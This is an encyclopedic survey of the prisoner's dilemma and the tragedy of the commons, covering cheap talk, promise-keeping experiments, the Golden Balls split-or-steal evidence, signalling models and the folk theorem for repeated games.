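# Communication, Agreements and Coalitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Tragedy of the Commons

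## The prisoner's dilemma, the commons, and what would count as resolving them

In game theory, a game is a situation in which several people each choose an action and the result for each depends on what all of them choose. The prisoner's dilemma is a game with two players in which each earns more by acting against their common interest, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both do this than if neither does. The tragedy of the commons is the same problem among many people who share a resource, such as a pasture or a fishing ground. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have used the two models to think about arms races, overfishing, acid rain and cooperation between states. Much of their work is about whether the players do better if they can talk beforehand, if they will meet again, if a court will enforce their promises, or if only some of them band together.

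### Two players

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which a prosecutor makes the same offer to two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. To *cooperate* usually means to take the action that is best for the group (here, staying silent), and to *defect* means to take the action that is better for the individual whatever the others do (here, confessing).

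With numbers in place of prison terms, and Row's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting gives Row a higher payoff in both cases, so it *strictly dominates* cooperating. The same is true for Column. Two players who each want the higher payoff therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

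As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player needs to know only his own payoffs to follow the argument for defecting, not what the other wants or believes. This is also why the argument is so hard to rebut. Column can reassure Row only about what Column will do, and that makes no difference to which action gives Row the higher payoff.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only his own. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. A player who alone switches from it to cooperating lowers his payoff from 1 to 0. Under mutual cooperation, either player can raise his payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting, and when only one player cooperates, he can raise his from 0 to 1 by defecting. Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation to the equilibrium, since it gives each of them 3 instead of 1.

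Only the order of the four payoffs matters here, but many writers also require the payoff for mutual cooperation to be at least the average of the two payoffs when one player defects and the other cooperates. Since 3 is more than 2.5, two players who meet often cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

### Ten herders

Suppose ten herders share a meadow, and each decides whether to hold back one animal. Holding it back costs the herder 2.5 in lost profit. The grass it would have eaten is worth 1 to each of the ten herders, including him.

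| How many of the other nine hold back | Payoff if he holds back | Payoff if he does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 9 |

Each herder gains 1.5 by putting the animal out, whatever the others do, because he keeps 2.5 and loses only his own share of the benefit, which is 1. Putting the animal out is therefore the dominant strategy, and the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to hold back, which leaves everybody with 0. Yet each animal held back gives the group 10 in total, while the herder who holds it back gives up 2.5. If all ten held back, each would get 7.5.

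If one herder puts his animal out while the other nine hold theirs back, he gets 9 and each of them gets 6.5. He is a *free rider*, someone who enjoys the others' cooperation without cooperating. With ten players, unlike with two, part of the group can also gain by cooperating on its own. Three herders who hold back gain 0.5 each even if nobody joins them, while the other seven gain 3 each without holding back. Two herders who tried the same would lose 0.5 each.

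The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of her book *Governing the Commons*, argued that free riding is central to the commons, the prisoner's dilemma and Mancur Olson's theory of collective action. Olson, an economist, argued in 1965 that rational, self-interested people will not act in their common interest unless the group is quite small or something coerces them. He left open what happens in middle-sized groups, which he defined by how noticeable each member's conduct is to the others rather than by a number of members. Two prisoners can tell from their sentences who confessed, but a herder who finds the grass short may not know whose animal ate it.

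A commons differs from the two-player dilemma in more than the number of players. Economists call what the users share a *common-pool resource*. It is hard to keep people from using it, and what one user takes is no longer there for the others, like fish caught by one boat. In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, the second chapter of her book, Ostrom contrasted it with a public good such as a weather forecast, which one person can use without leaving less for the next.

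That difference affects what cooperation consists of. In the laboratory game that economists use for public goods, the group does best when everyone contributes everything. In a commons, the group does best with a moderate rate of use, as Agranov notes in *Communication in Games*, her survey of the experiments, and an empty meadow would feed nobody. The ten herders each decide about only one animal, and their other animals graze regardless, so full cooperation already means partial use. Real herders would first have to find out the right number of animals, and they could agree on the need for restraint and still quarrel over that number.

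A commons can also collapse. Ostrom distinguished the stock (the fishing ground) from the flow it yields (the tons of fish caught in a year). The stock lasts as long as the average catch does not exceed the rate at which the fish replace themselves. Heavier use may destroy the stock's capacity to produce anything. The lone cooperator then fares worse than the prisoner who stays silent while his partner talks. As the National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) describes, the resource collapses anyway, and the lone cooperator has lost the share he could have taken in the meantime. People who expect this have good reason to take what they can now, which hastens the collapse.

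### From Rand to Hardin

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the two-player game at the Rand Corporation, an American institute for military research, to test the theory of equilibrium that John Nash was then developing. They doubted that people would play equilibria, and they looked for a game in which doing so would leave them much worse off. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, describes a pair who played the game a hundred times for pennies in January 1950. Constant defection would have earned the two players nothing and 50 cents respectively, while constant cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They finished with 40 cents and 65 cents, more than the equilibrium would have given them but less than full cooperation.

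Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the equilibrium theory. Nash wrote to them, objecting that they had not tested the theory, because a hundred plays between the same two people amount to one long game in which each can react to what the other did before. They printed his comment in their report but kept their interpretation.

Another mathematician, Albert Tucker, made up the story of the prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005) dates Tucker's handout to May 1950.

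The commons has a separate origin in the economics of fishing. In 1951 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island and found more fishermen and traps than before, but no increase in the catch. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, attributed this to the fact that nobody owns the sea. Suppose a day's fishing costs a boat 10, and four boats each land a catch worth 20. A fifth boat reduces every boat's catch to 17. Its owner makes a profit of 7, but the total catch rises by only 5, from 80 to 85, which is less than the 10 he spent. More boats join until the average catch is worth no more than the cost of going out, and nobody makes a profit. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, trace tradable fishing quotas to this argument.

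The problem takes its name from *The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968). His example was a pasture open to all. Each herder gets the whole profit from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage, so each keeps adding animals. "Ruin is the destination toward which all men rush", he wrote. His main subject was human population growth, for which the pasture was a metaphor. As a remedy he proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Ten years later he saw only two alternatives to the open commons, private enterprise or socialism, with whatever force was needed to make the change last. Economists have since disputed both his diagnosis and his remedy. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's account conceptually flawed because it blames free will in a world of limited capacity, and prefers the earlier writers on property rights, including Gordon. Ostrom replied, using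 field evidence, that users often write and enforce their own rules.

### Three meanings of "resolve"

A claim that talking, meeting again or a treaty has resolved such a dilemma can mean three different things.

Resolving the dilemma may mean that the equilibria change while the payoffs and moves stay the same. This cannot happen in a single play, because a dominant action is best whatever a player hears or expects. But if the same two people will probably meet again, a player who defects today may be punished tomorrow, so steady cooperation can be an equilibrium of the whole series. Strictly speaking, the series is a new game, as Nash told Flood and Dresher. It still makes sense to keep this case separate from the next one, because the players need nothing from outside and each meeting, taken alone, gives them the same incentive to defect as before.

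Resolving the dilemma may also mean replacing it with a different game. A fine of 3 on every defection turns the 5 in the matrix into 2 and the 1 into −2, which makes cooperating the dominant action. The difficulty is now in enforcing the fine. In Ostrom's example, two herders earn 10 each if both limit their grazing and 0 each if neither does. If only one does, he loses 1 and the other earns 11. An authority that fines overgrazing 2 and never makes mistakes makes restraint the equilibrium. But if it is right only 70 per cent of the time, it misses three offenders in ten and fines three innocent herders in ten, so the average fine is 0.6 for restraint and 1.4 for overgrazing. If his neighbour limits grazing, a herder then gets an average of 9.4 by doing the same and 9.6 by overgrazing. If his neighbour overgrazes, he gets −1.6 by limiting his grazing and −1.4 by overgrazing. Both therefore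 overgraze and get −1.4 each, which is worse than the 0 they would get with no authority. With these payoffs, the authority has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time to make restraint the better choice. Ostrom also considered having the herders write their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. This is worthwhile for them as long as each herder's share of the enforcement cost is below 10, which is what each gains from cooperating.

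The remaining possibility is that people cooperate although, in theory, they should not. Flood and Dresher believed they had seen this, and experimenters have seen it repeatedly since, most of all when the players can talk. Agranov reports a fairly strong consensus that communication makes people in such games choose the jointly best actions more often, even though the messages bind nobody and defecting remains the only equilibrium. In these cases the game and its equilibrium are unchanged, and the puzzle is why the players behave as they do.

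### Money and everything else

How deep that puzzle goes depends on what the numbers in the matrix represent. In theory, a payoff, or *utility*, covers everything a player cares about, including income, conscience, reputation and feelings about the other player. Players need not be selfish, so two philanthropists with rival causes could be in a prisoner's dilemma. In practice, experimenters control only the monetary part of the payoff. Ostrom (2009) complained in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, that economists had come to equate utility with something they could measure, such as expected profit.

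The gap can be large enough to change the game. Ostrom noted that people who have internalized the norm of keeping promises feel shame and guilt when they break one. Suppose guilt reduces a player's payoff from defecting on a cooperator from 5 to 2.5, less than the 3 he gets by cooperating. If both players feel this way, mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because neither player feels guilty about defecting on a defector, and a payoff of 1 is still better than 0. The prisoner's dilemma has become, for the players, a problem of trust in which each wants to cooperate if the other will. Talk could help a great deal here, since each wants to know what the other intends to do.

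Experimenters ran into this problem early. Roth describes a 1954 study in which Nash and three colleagues had people bargain for real money in games with several players. When the players' positions were symmetrical, they often settled on equal shares, and the four suggested using asymmetrical games in future experiments, because these have no obviously fair division. Roth takes them to have seen that a sense of fairness may outweigh the money, so that the subjects are playing a different game from the one the experimenter set.

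A player who cooperates in the laboratory may therefore be failing to pursue his own interest, or he may be pursuing it competently in a game whose payoffs the experimenter cannot see. Defenders of the theory can choose the second description every time, and then no experiment could count against it. The choice matters less for finding out whether talk works. Experimenters can give two groups the same game for the same money and let only one group talk. The difference in how often the groups cooperate then measures the effect of talking, whatever the players cared about.

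## A single game with talk beforehand

Two players who face the matrix of 5, 3, 1 and 0 may talk for as long as they like, then go into separate rooms, choose once and never meet again. Their conversation is *cheap talk*, meaning that the messages are not binding and sending them does not change the payoffs. The players have no court to enforce promises and no future meeting to consider, so any effect the conversation has must come from the words themselves.

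### Why a promise should carry no information

Whatever was said, Row leaves the conversation believing that Column will cooperate with some probability p. Row's expected payoff from cooperating is 3p, since he gets 3 if Column cooperates and 0 if Column defects. His expected payoff from defecting is 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is higher by 1 + p. Talk can change p, but the gain from defecting always stays between 1 and 2, and a convincing promise from Column increases that gain by raising p.

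The same reasoning applies to the larger game of talking and then choosing. A strategy in that game is a plan of what to say and what to do after each conversation. Suppose Row's plan had him cooperate after some conversation that really takes place. He could say the same things, defect at the end and gain 1 + p, and Column could not respond, because both choose at once. No such plan can therefore be part of a Nash equilibrium. The game with talk has many equilibria, which differ in what the players say, but all of them end in mutual defection.

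A promise also gives the listener no information about what the speaker will do. Suppose hearing "I will cooperate" made Column more likely to cooperate. A Row who meant it would gain by saying it, because he gets 3 instead of 0 when Column cooperates. A Row who planned to defect would gain too, because he gets 5 instead of 1. Both would make the promise, so Column could not use it to tell them apart.

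*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for a message about the speaker's own plans. A message is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is *self-committing* if a speaker who thinks the listener believes it has reason to do as he said. In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will cooperate" fails both tests, and a listener who believed it would still have no reason to cooperate in return.

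### Games in which talk can choose between equilibria

Farrell and Rabin thought cheap talk could be useful in some games. In one of their examples, Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together in a town with three good restaurants and a poor one. Any restaurant is an equilibrium if both go there. Susan says she is going to one of the good ones. She would not say so if she were going elsewhere, and once she thinks Roberto believes her, she wants to go there herself. Her remark therefore passes both tests, and they eat together. In another equilibrium, Roberto ignores what Susan says and Susan, knowing this, might as well say anything. Farrell and Rabin regarded that as absurd between people who share a language.

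Talk helps less when the players prefer different equilibria. In the battle of the sexes, a couple would rather spend the evening together than apart, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If both announce a plan at the same moment, each may name their own favourite, which leaves the choice unsettled. Agranov reports a 1989 experiment on such a game by Cooper and colleagues. Pairs coordinated 48 per cent of the time without messages, only 55 per cent when both players could announce an intention, and 95 per cent when just one could.

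The stag hunt is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Two hunters each go after a stag, which takes both of them, or after rabbits, which one can catch alone. Farrell and Rabin use these payoffs, with Artemis's first:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt rabbits. If Artemis thinks Calliope will hunt stag with probability p, she expects 9p from hunting stag and 7 + p from hunting rabbits, so she will hunt stag only if p is greater than 7/8. The obstacle to the better equilibrium is *strategic uncertainty*, doubt about what the other player will do. One would expect talk to remove this doubt.

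The game theorist Robert Aumann objected to this in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Suppose Artemis has privately decided to hunt rabbits. She gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag, because she then has the rabbits to herself, and 7 if Calliope hunts rabbits too. She therefore wants Calliope to hunt stag whatever she herself plans, and will say "I am hunting stag" in either case. Her message is self-committing, since she would want to keep to it if she thought Calliope believed it, but it is not self-signaling. Calliope learns nothing from it, and their agreement leaves them as unsure of each other as before.

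Farrell had pointed out in 1988 that the argument depends on when Artemis makes up her mind. If she has already decided when she speaks, Aumann is right. If she decides after speaking, and expects Calliope to believe her, she does best to hunt stag, as she said she would.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had senders write their message either before or after choosing their action. He re-paired students in Barcelona for each of ten rounds, and one member of each pair marked on a slip of paper which action he intended to take. When the message came first, 95 per cent of senders in three versions of the stag hunt announced the risky action, and both players then took it in 86 per cent of all pairs. Without messages, both took it in 13 to 21 per cent of pairs, depending on the payoffs. When the sender had to write down his action before the message, behaviour was much less predictable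 and not dramatically different from behaviour without messages.

Other experiments support Aumann's view that agreements are fragile when each player strictly prefers one choice by the other. Charness summarizes one by Clark and colleagues, *When Are Nash Equilibria Self Enforcing?* (2001), in which both players sent messages. Although 81 per cent of the messages announced the risky action, players took it only 42 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent without messages. In a similar game, a player who takes the safe action gets the same whatever the other does, so he has no motive to mislead. There, players who could send messages took the risky action 77 per cent of the time. Aumann's argument identifies a real weakness in such agreements, but Charness's own results show that they can still work.

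Aumann's objection also matters for the prisoner's dilemma, because enough guilt about defecting on a cooperator turns that game into something like a stag hunt. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this happens when guilt lowers the payoff from defecting on a cooperator by an amount g greater than 2. A player who plans to defect gets 5 − g if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, so he still wants the other to cooperate as long as g is below 4. Aumann's objection therefore applies to a promise to cooperate when g is between 2 and 4. When g is above 4, a player who plans to defect would rather the other defected too, so the promise becomes self-signaling.

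### How much talk changes behaviour

Experimenters have compared groups that talk with groups that do not since the late 1950s. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 such comparisons from prisoner's dilemmas and related games with many players. The average effect was d = 1.01, which is very large by the standards of social psychology. Here d is the difference between the averages of the talking and silent groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ within the groups. This makes it possible to compare experiments that use different games and different sums of money. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a d of about 1 means that the average person in a talking group cooperates more than 84 per cent of the people in silent groups do. For a choice between cooperating and defecting, it corresponds by the usual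 conversions to a rise from, say, 30 per cent cooperating to about 70 per cent.

The form of the talk mattered a good deal. Balliet's average was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, which would raise the same 30 per cent to about three-quarters and a little under half respectively. Agranov describes an experiment by Brosig and colleagues in which people played a game of contributions to a common fund. Those who could only hear each other did significantly worse than those who met by video conference, and video did as well as meeting in person. Seeing faces seems to account for much of the advantage of face-to-face discussion.

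In a 1995 meta-analysis of prisoner's dilemma experiments, David Sally found more cooperation when the other player had made an explicit but non-binding promise.

The effect shrinks when players may only tick an intended action. Charness gave some of his subjects a prisoner's dilemma with the same slips of paper that had worked well in the stag hunt. Of the senders, 79 per cent announced that they would cooperate, but only about one in ten of those did. Receivers showed little trust either, and both players cooperated in just 2 of 90 pairs. Charness ran this game to test whether people in the stag hunt had merely felt bound by what they had written, and found that they plainly had not. He did not report a version of the dilemma without messages, so his figures don't show how much difference the announcements made.

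Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared play with and without messages. Students in Pittsburgh played ten rounds, each against a different opponent. In the version with messages, one randomly chosen member of each pair could send the other an intended action by computer from the second round on. Cooperation was 22 per cent without messages and 40 per cent with them. About half of the senders who announced cooperation cooperated, and 85 per cent of those who announced defection defected. Receivers cooperated 50 per cent of the time after a message announcing cooperation and 16 per cent after one announcing defection. Given how senders behaved, a receiver who was told to expect cooperation could expect about 61 points from defecting and 41 from cooperating.

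Agranov counts both experiments as evidence that announcing intentions does little or nothing in social dilemmas. That fits Charness's result, but the rise from 22 to 40 per cent in the Pittsburgh experiment corresponds to a d of about 0.5, close to Balliet's average for written messages. The payoffs probably explain part of the difference between the two results. In Charness's game, defecting earned a player 30 more than cooperating if the other player cooperated and 60 more if the other defected, while mutual cooperation gave each player only 20 more than mutual defection. In the Pittsburgh game the corresponding figures were 10, 30 and 30, so players gave up less by cooperating and could gain more from it.

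Other experiments have found that communication has less effect. Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, cite three in which people could only state how much they intended to contribute to a common fund. The statements raised contributions in none of the three and lowered them in one. In a related game, where one player decides whether to trust another with money, Bracht and Feltovich found that a prepared message had little effect, while showing the first player the second player's earlier behavior raised cooperation substantially.

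### Split or steal

Laboratory stakes are small, so promises that hold there might not hold when more money is at risk. The British television show *Golden Balls* (2007–2009) provides a rough test. Two finalists who had never met before the show played for a jackpot. Each secretly chose to split or steal. If both split, each took half; if only one stole, that player took everything; and if both stole, neither got anything. Before choosing, they had a short time to talk, which most finalists spent reassuring each other.

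This is a weak form of the prisoner's dilemma. If the opponent splits, stealing doubles the player's winnings, but if the opponent steals, the player gets nothing either way. In the ordinary dilemma, a player whose opponent defects does better by defecting too.

van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied 574 finalists in 287 episodes. The average jackpot was £13,416 and the median £4,300, and in one episode a trainee accountant stole £100,150 from the man opposite her. Overall 53 per cent chose to split. For jackpots up to £500 the share was 73 per cent, and it fell to about 45 per cent for larger ones and then stayed there. Splitting did not vanish even when a year's wages were at stake, although the cameras may have made some people reluctant to look greedy.

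About half of the finalists explicitly promised to split, and they were roughly 31 percentage points more likely to split than comparable finalists who made no such promise. The promises were therefore informative, contrary to the argument that honest and dishonest players would both make them. Opponents did not use this information, and those who received a promise were, if anything, slightly less likely to split. Both players split in 31 per cent of episodes, close to the 28 per cent expected if their choices had been independent, so the talk did not lead finalists to coordinate their choices.

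All the finalists talked before choosing, so we can't tell from the show how much of the splitting was caused by the talk. Promising to split may have made people more likely to do it, or people who already meant to split may have been more willing to promise. Belot and colleagues found some support for the second explanation in a Dutch show with a similar final. Players who volunteered a promise cooperated more often there, but players who promised because the host prompted them did not.

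The wording of a player's statement also helps predict whether the player will cooperate. Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019), in *Malleable Lies*, started from the idea that people who plan to steal dislike telling an outright lie and prefer a statement they can later interpret as true. They sorted the statements in a high-stakes show of this kind by whether they were explicit or implicit, and conditional or unconditional. "I will split" is explicit and unconditional. "Nobody should go home with nothing tonight" implies a promise without making one. "I'll split if you do" leaves the speaker a way out, since he cannot see the other player's choice before he makes his own. Players whose statements had an implicit or conditional element were less likely to cooperate.

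### Why people keep their word

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg proposed in 2006 that people keep promises because they feel guilty about disappointing others. On this account, a promise works by raising what the promiser thinks the other person expects. Suppose Row expects Column to cooperate, and loses one point of satisfaction for every point by which he disappoints Column. If Row believes Column sees a 30 per cent chance that he will cooperate, he believes Column expects 0.9 points on average. Defecting would then give Row 5 − 0.9 = 4.1, which is more than the 3 he gets by cooperating. If Row promises to cooperate and comes to think Column is 90 per cent sure of him, the expected amount rises to 2.7. Defecting would then give Row only 2.3, so he cooperates.

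Charness and Dufwenberg tested the idea with a game in which player A can either take a safe payment or trust player B, who then earns more by letting A down. A sometimes gets a low payment by chance even when B has acted well, so A cannot be certain that B let him down. Agranov reports that messages B wrote himself made A somewhat more willing to trust him. When Charness and Dufwenberg later let B send only a prepared sentence, "I promise to choose Roll", it did not have that effect.

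People might instead dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects. In 2008 the economist Christoph Vanberg separated this motive from guilt about disappointing others' expectations by switching some players' partners after they had exchanged messages. Some players learned that somebody else had made a promise to their new partner. The new partner did not know about the switch, so he expected as much as the original partner had. Guilt alone would have led players to honour that promise as readily as their own, but they were less likely to honour it. Vanberg concluded that people have a preference for keeping their promises that others' expectations do not fully explain.

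If a player loses more than 2 points in the matrix by breaking a promise, a player who has promised to cooperate will do so whatever the other does. But the players must first decide whether to promise, and that choice is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each knows that the other would keep a promise. If Column promises, Row gets 3 by promising too and 5 by keeping quiet and defecting. If Column does not promise, Row gets 0 by promising and 1 by keeping quiet. Row therefore does better by keeping quiet in both cases, and the same is true of Column. It helps if Column offers, "I will promise if you will", because Row then gets 3 by promising and only 1 by keeping quiet. People can make such an offer in conversation but not by ticking a box, which may be one reason why free talk does better.

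Talk may also create a group identity, as Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes argued in 1988, so that members care about the group's result as well as their own. If Row values each point of Column's at more than two-thirds of a point of his own, cooperating becomes his best choice whatever Column does. Against a cooperator, counting the value he places on Column's points, cooperating is then worth more than 3 + 2 = 5 to him and defecting exactly 5.

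One can test this by letting people talk about something else. In 1977, Dawes and colleagues had groups estimate the distribution of incomes in an American state, and this did not increase cooperation. *How communication increases interpersonal cooperation in mixed-motive situations* reports a similar result for a prisoner's dilemma with three choices. Talk about the task helped, apparently by calling up norms of fairness and trust, but unrelated talk did not. However, experimenters in these studies often had to forbid people to discuss a game they already knew about, which made the conversations unnatural.

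Hoenow and Pourviseh avoided this in an experiment with 216 villagers in northern Namibia. Some groups talked about an unrelated topic before they heard of the game, some discussed the game itself, and some did not talk. Unrelated talk raised contributions to a common fund, and talk about the game raised them further. Both kinds of talk worked mainly among people who were not already close. Conversation seems to substitute for friendship, which fits the idea that talk works partly by changing the relationship. Promises seem to better explain the additional effect of discussing the game.

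Talk may also help by reducing doubt about what the others will do, which Agranov lists among the main reasons why it works. Reducing doubt is not enough in a true prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better by 1 + p for every value of p. It can sway only someone who already wants to cooperate with a cooperator, whether from guilt, fairness or some other motive. Farrell and Rabin suspected that many people are like that, and remarked that when people play the dilemma for moderate stakes, it is "really a coordination game". The evidence on doubt is mixed. The receivers in Pittsburgh responded strongly to friendly messages, but the finalists on television did not respond to promises, and in Namibia talk barely changed what people expected of the others in their group. Balliet found larger effects in larger groups. Agranov points out that one would expect the reverse if talk worked mainly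 by removing doubt, since a large group contains more people to be unsure of.

If we count everything the players care about, none of these explanations leaves them in a prisoner's dilemma. Dislike of breaking promises, guilt and concern for the group all change the payoffs, and reassurance helps only if the payoffs were different from the start. A player who minds lying is not even engaging in cheap talk, because his words change what he gets from defecting. The only account that preserves the dilemma is that people cooperate by mistake because they have not understood the game. Hoenow and Pourviseh checked this too, and found that the villagers who discussed the game understood it better, but that this did not explain their higher contributions. The experiments therefore do not refute the proof that talk has no effect in a prisoner's dilemma. The proof describes Charness's senders rather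 well, but not the many people who evidently mind breaking a promise.

### Whether honest signals can survive selection

People who keep their promises earn less money than those who promise and cheat, so if people tend to imitate whoever earns more, promise keepers should become rare. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (Song, Shen and Han, 2025) examines this in a mathematical model. Each player may signal an intention to cooperate, then cooperates or defects. Both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. Someone who defects on a cooperator gets 1 + r, and the cooperator gets −r, so r measures how severe the dilemma is.

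The model has four types of player. Unconditional cooperators signal and cooperate. Conditional cooperators signal, and cooperate only with others who signal. Strategic defectors signal and then defect. Plain defectors neither signal nor cooperate. Conditional cooperators and strategic defectors use signals strategically, so the model subtracts a small amount from their payoffs for the effort of reasoning.

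When any player can meet any other, cooperation fails unless imitation is nearly random. Strategic defectors look the same as conditional cooperators and earn 1 + r from them, while conditional cooperators earn only 1 from each other, so strategic defectors spread. Once they have taken over, signalling benefits nobody, and plain defectors replace them because reasoning lowers the strategic defectors' payoff.

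The result changes when players sit on a grid and interact only with their four neighbours. Cooperators can then form clusters and earn most of their payoffs from each other. Clustering can protect cooperators without signals if the dilemma is mild. Signals allow cooperation to survive in harsher dilemmas too, provided that the payoff deducted for reasoning is neither negligible nor too large. Conditional cooperators replace plain defectors in parts of the grid, and unconditional cooperators then spread there.

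Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026) suspected that the choice of four types had influenced this result, so in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* they included all eight that the rules allow. Defectors still won in the mixed population. On the grid, high cooperation now extended to an r of about 0.3, instead of fading above 0.15. Much of the difference came from an unlikely type, a player who never signals, defects against those who do and cooperates with those who don't. Strategic defectors were fragile, but they still did considerable damage when the dilemma was severe and reasoning costs were moderate.

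These players have no memory, but they keep the same neighbours throughout, unlike strangers in a laboratory. Subjects paired at random are more like the mixed population, and in Duffy and Feltovich's dilemma cooperation fell over the ten rounds, with or without messages. People may still have formed a habit of keeping promises among neighbours, where it benefited them, and brought that habit to the laboratory.

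## The same two players meeting again: the folk theorem

If two players know they will meet again, each can reward or punish the other for what he did before. In theory, whether this helps them depends on whether they know which meeting will be the last.

### A known last round

Suppose Row and Column will play the matrix of 5, 3, 1 and 0 exactly ten times, and both know it. Nothing follows the tenth round, so both defect in it whatever has happened before. In the ninth round, each knows that the other will defect in the tenth in any case, so neither can be rewarded later for cooperating or punished for defecting, and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this *backward induction*. The only *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, meaning a plan of play that is an equilibrium after every possible history, is to defect in all ten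 rounds. Each player then gets 10 in total, when mutual cooperation would have given each of them 30.

The argument would fail if the single game had more than one equilibrium. Two hunters who meet ten times could plan to hunt stag together in the last round if both have behaved well until then, and to hunt rabbits otherwise. Players in a prisoner's dilemma have no such reward to withhold, because the single game's only equilibrium is for both to defect.

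Each player must also be certain that the other reasons in this way. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed how a little doubt can lead selfish players to cooperate. Suppose Row sees a 10 per cent chance that Column is stubborn, and will cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for ever, even against his own interest. With 25 rounds left, Row gets at most 5 + 24 = 29 by defecting now, because both will defect from then on. If he instead cooperates until Column defects, he gets 75 from a stubborn Column and, from a calculating one, at worst 0 now and 1 in each of the other 24 rounds. He therefore expects at least 0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 24 = 29.1. So a selfish Row cooperates while at least 25 rounds remain, and so does a selfish Column with the same doubt about Row.

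In the laboratory, people usually cooperate early in such games and defect towards the end, and with practice they start defecting sooner. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports an experiment in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection came earlier and earlier for several days, but its timing settled after about a week. About 40 per cent of the players resisted the trend, and cooperation did not unravel completely.

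### An uncertain last round

Now suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ. This is the players' *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next round counts compared with the current one. The game will eventually end, but the players never know that they are in the last round, so they cannot use backward induction, which starts from a known last round. On average the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is four if δ is 0.75.

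A player who follows *grim trigger* cooperates until anyone defects, then defects in every later round. If both players do this, each gets 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). If Row instead defects from the start, he gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). When δ is 0.75, he gets 12 by cooperating and 8 by defecting. When δ is 0.25, he gets 4 by cooperating and about 5.3 by defecting. When δ is 0.5, he gets 6 either way.

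The general condition uses four letters. T is the payoff from defecting on a cooperator (5 here), R the payoff from mutual cooperation (3), P the payoff from mutual defection (1) and S the payoff from cooperating with a defector (0). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

which is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The threat is credible, because once each player expects the other to defect for ever, defecting is his best reply. No strategy punishes a defection more severely, so when δ is below 0.5, steady cooperation is not an equilibrium at all.

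### The range of equilibria

Many other patterns of play can be equilibria. The *folk theorem*, which got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, describes how wide the range is. It relies on two ideas.

A pair of average payoffs is *feasible* if the players can reach it by mixing the four outcomes of the matrix. On a graph with Row's payoff along the bottom and Column's up the side, the feasible pairs fill the quadrilateral with corners at (1, 1), (5, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 5).

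A player's *minimum guaranteed payoff* is the lowest payoff the others can hold him to when he makes his best reply to what they do. In this game it is 1, because Row can always get at least 1 by defecting and can get no more than 1 if Column defects. Removing every point that gives either player less than 1 leaves a kite with corners at (1, 1), (4⅓, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4⅓).

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved the version that economists use most. If feasible payoffs give every player more than he gets in some Nash equilibrium of the single game, and the discount factor is close enough to 1, the repeated game has an equilibrium in which the players get those payoffs on average. The players follow a pattern of play that yields the payoffs, and if anyone departs from it, everyone plays that single-game equilibrium from then on. Friedman stated the result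 for Nash equilibria, but Fudenberg and Maskin point out that his strategies are also subgame-perfect.

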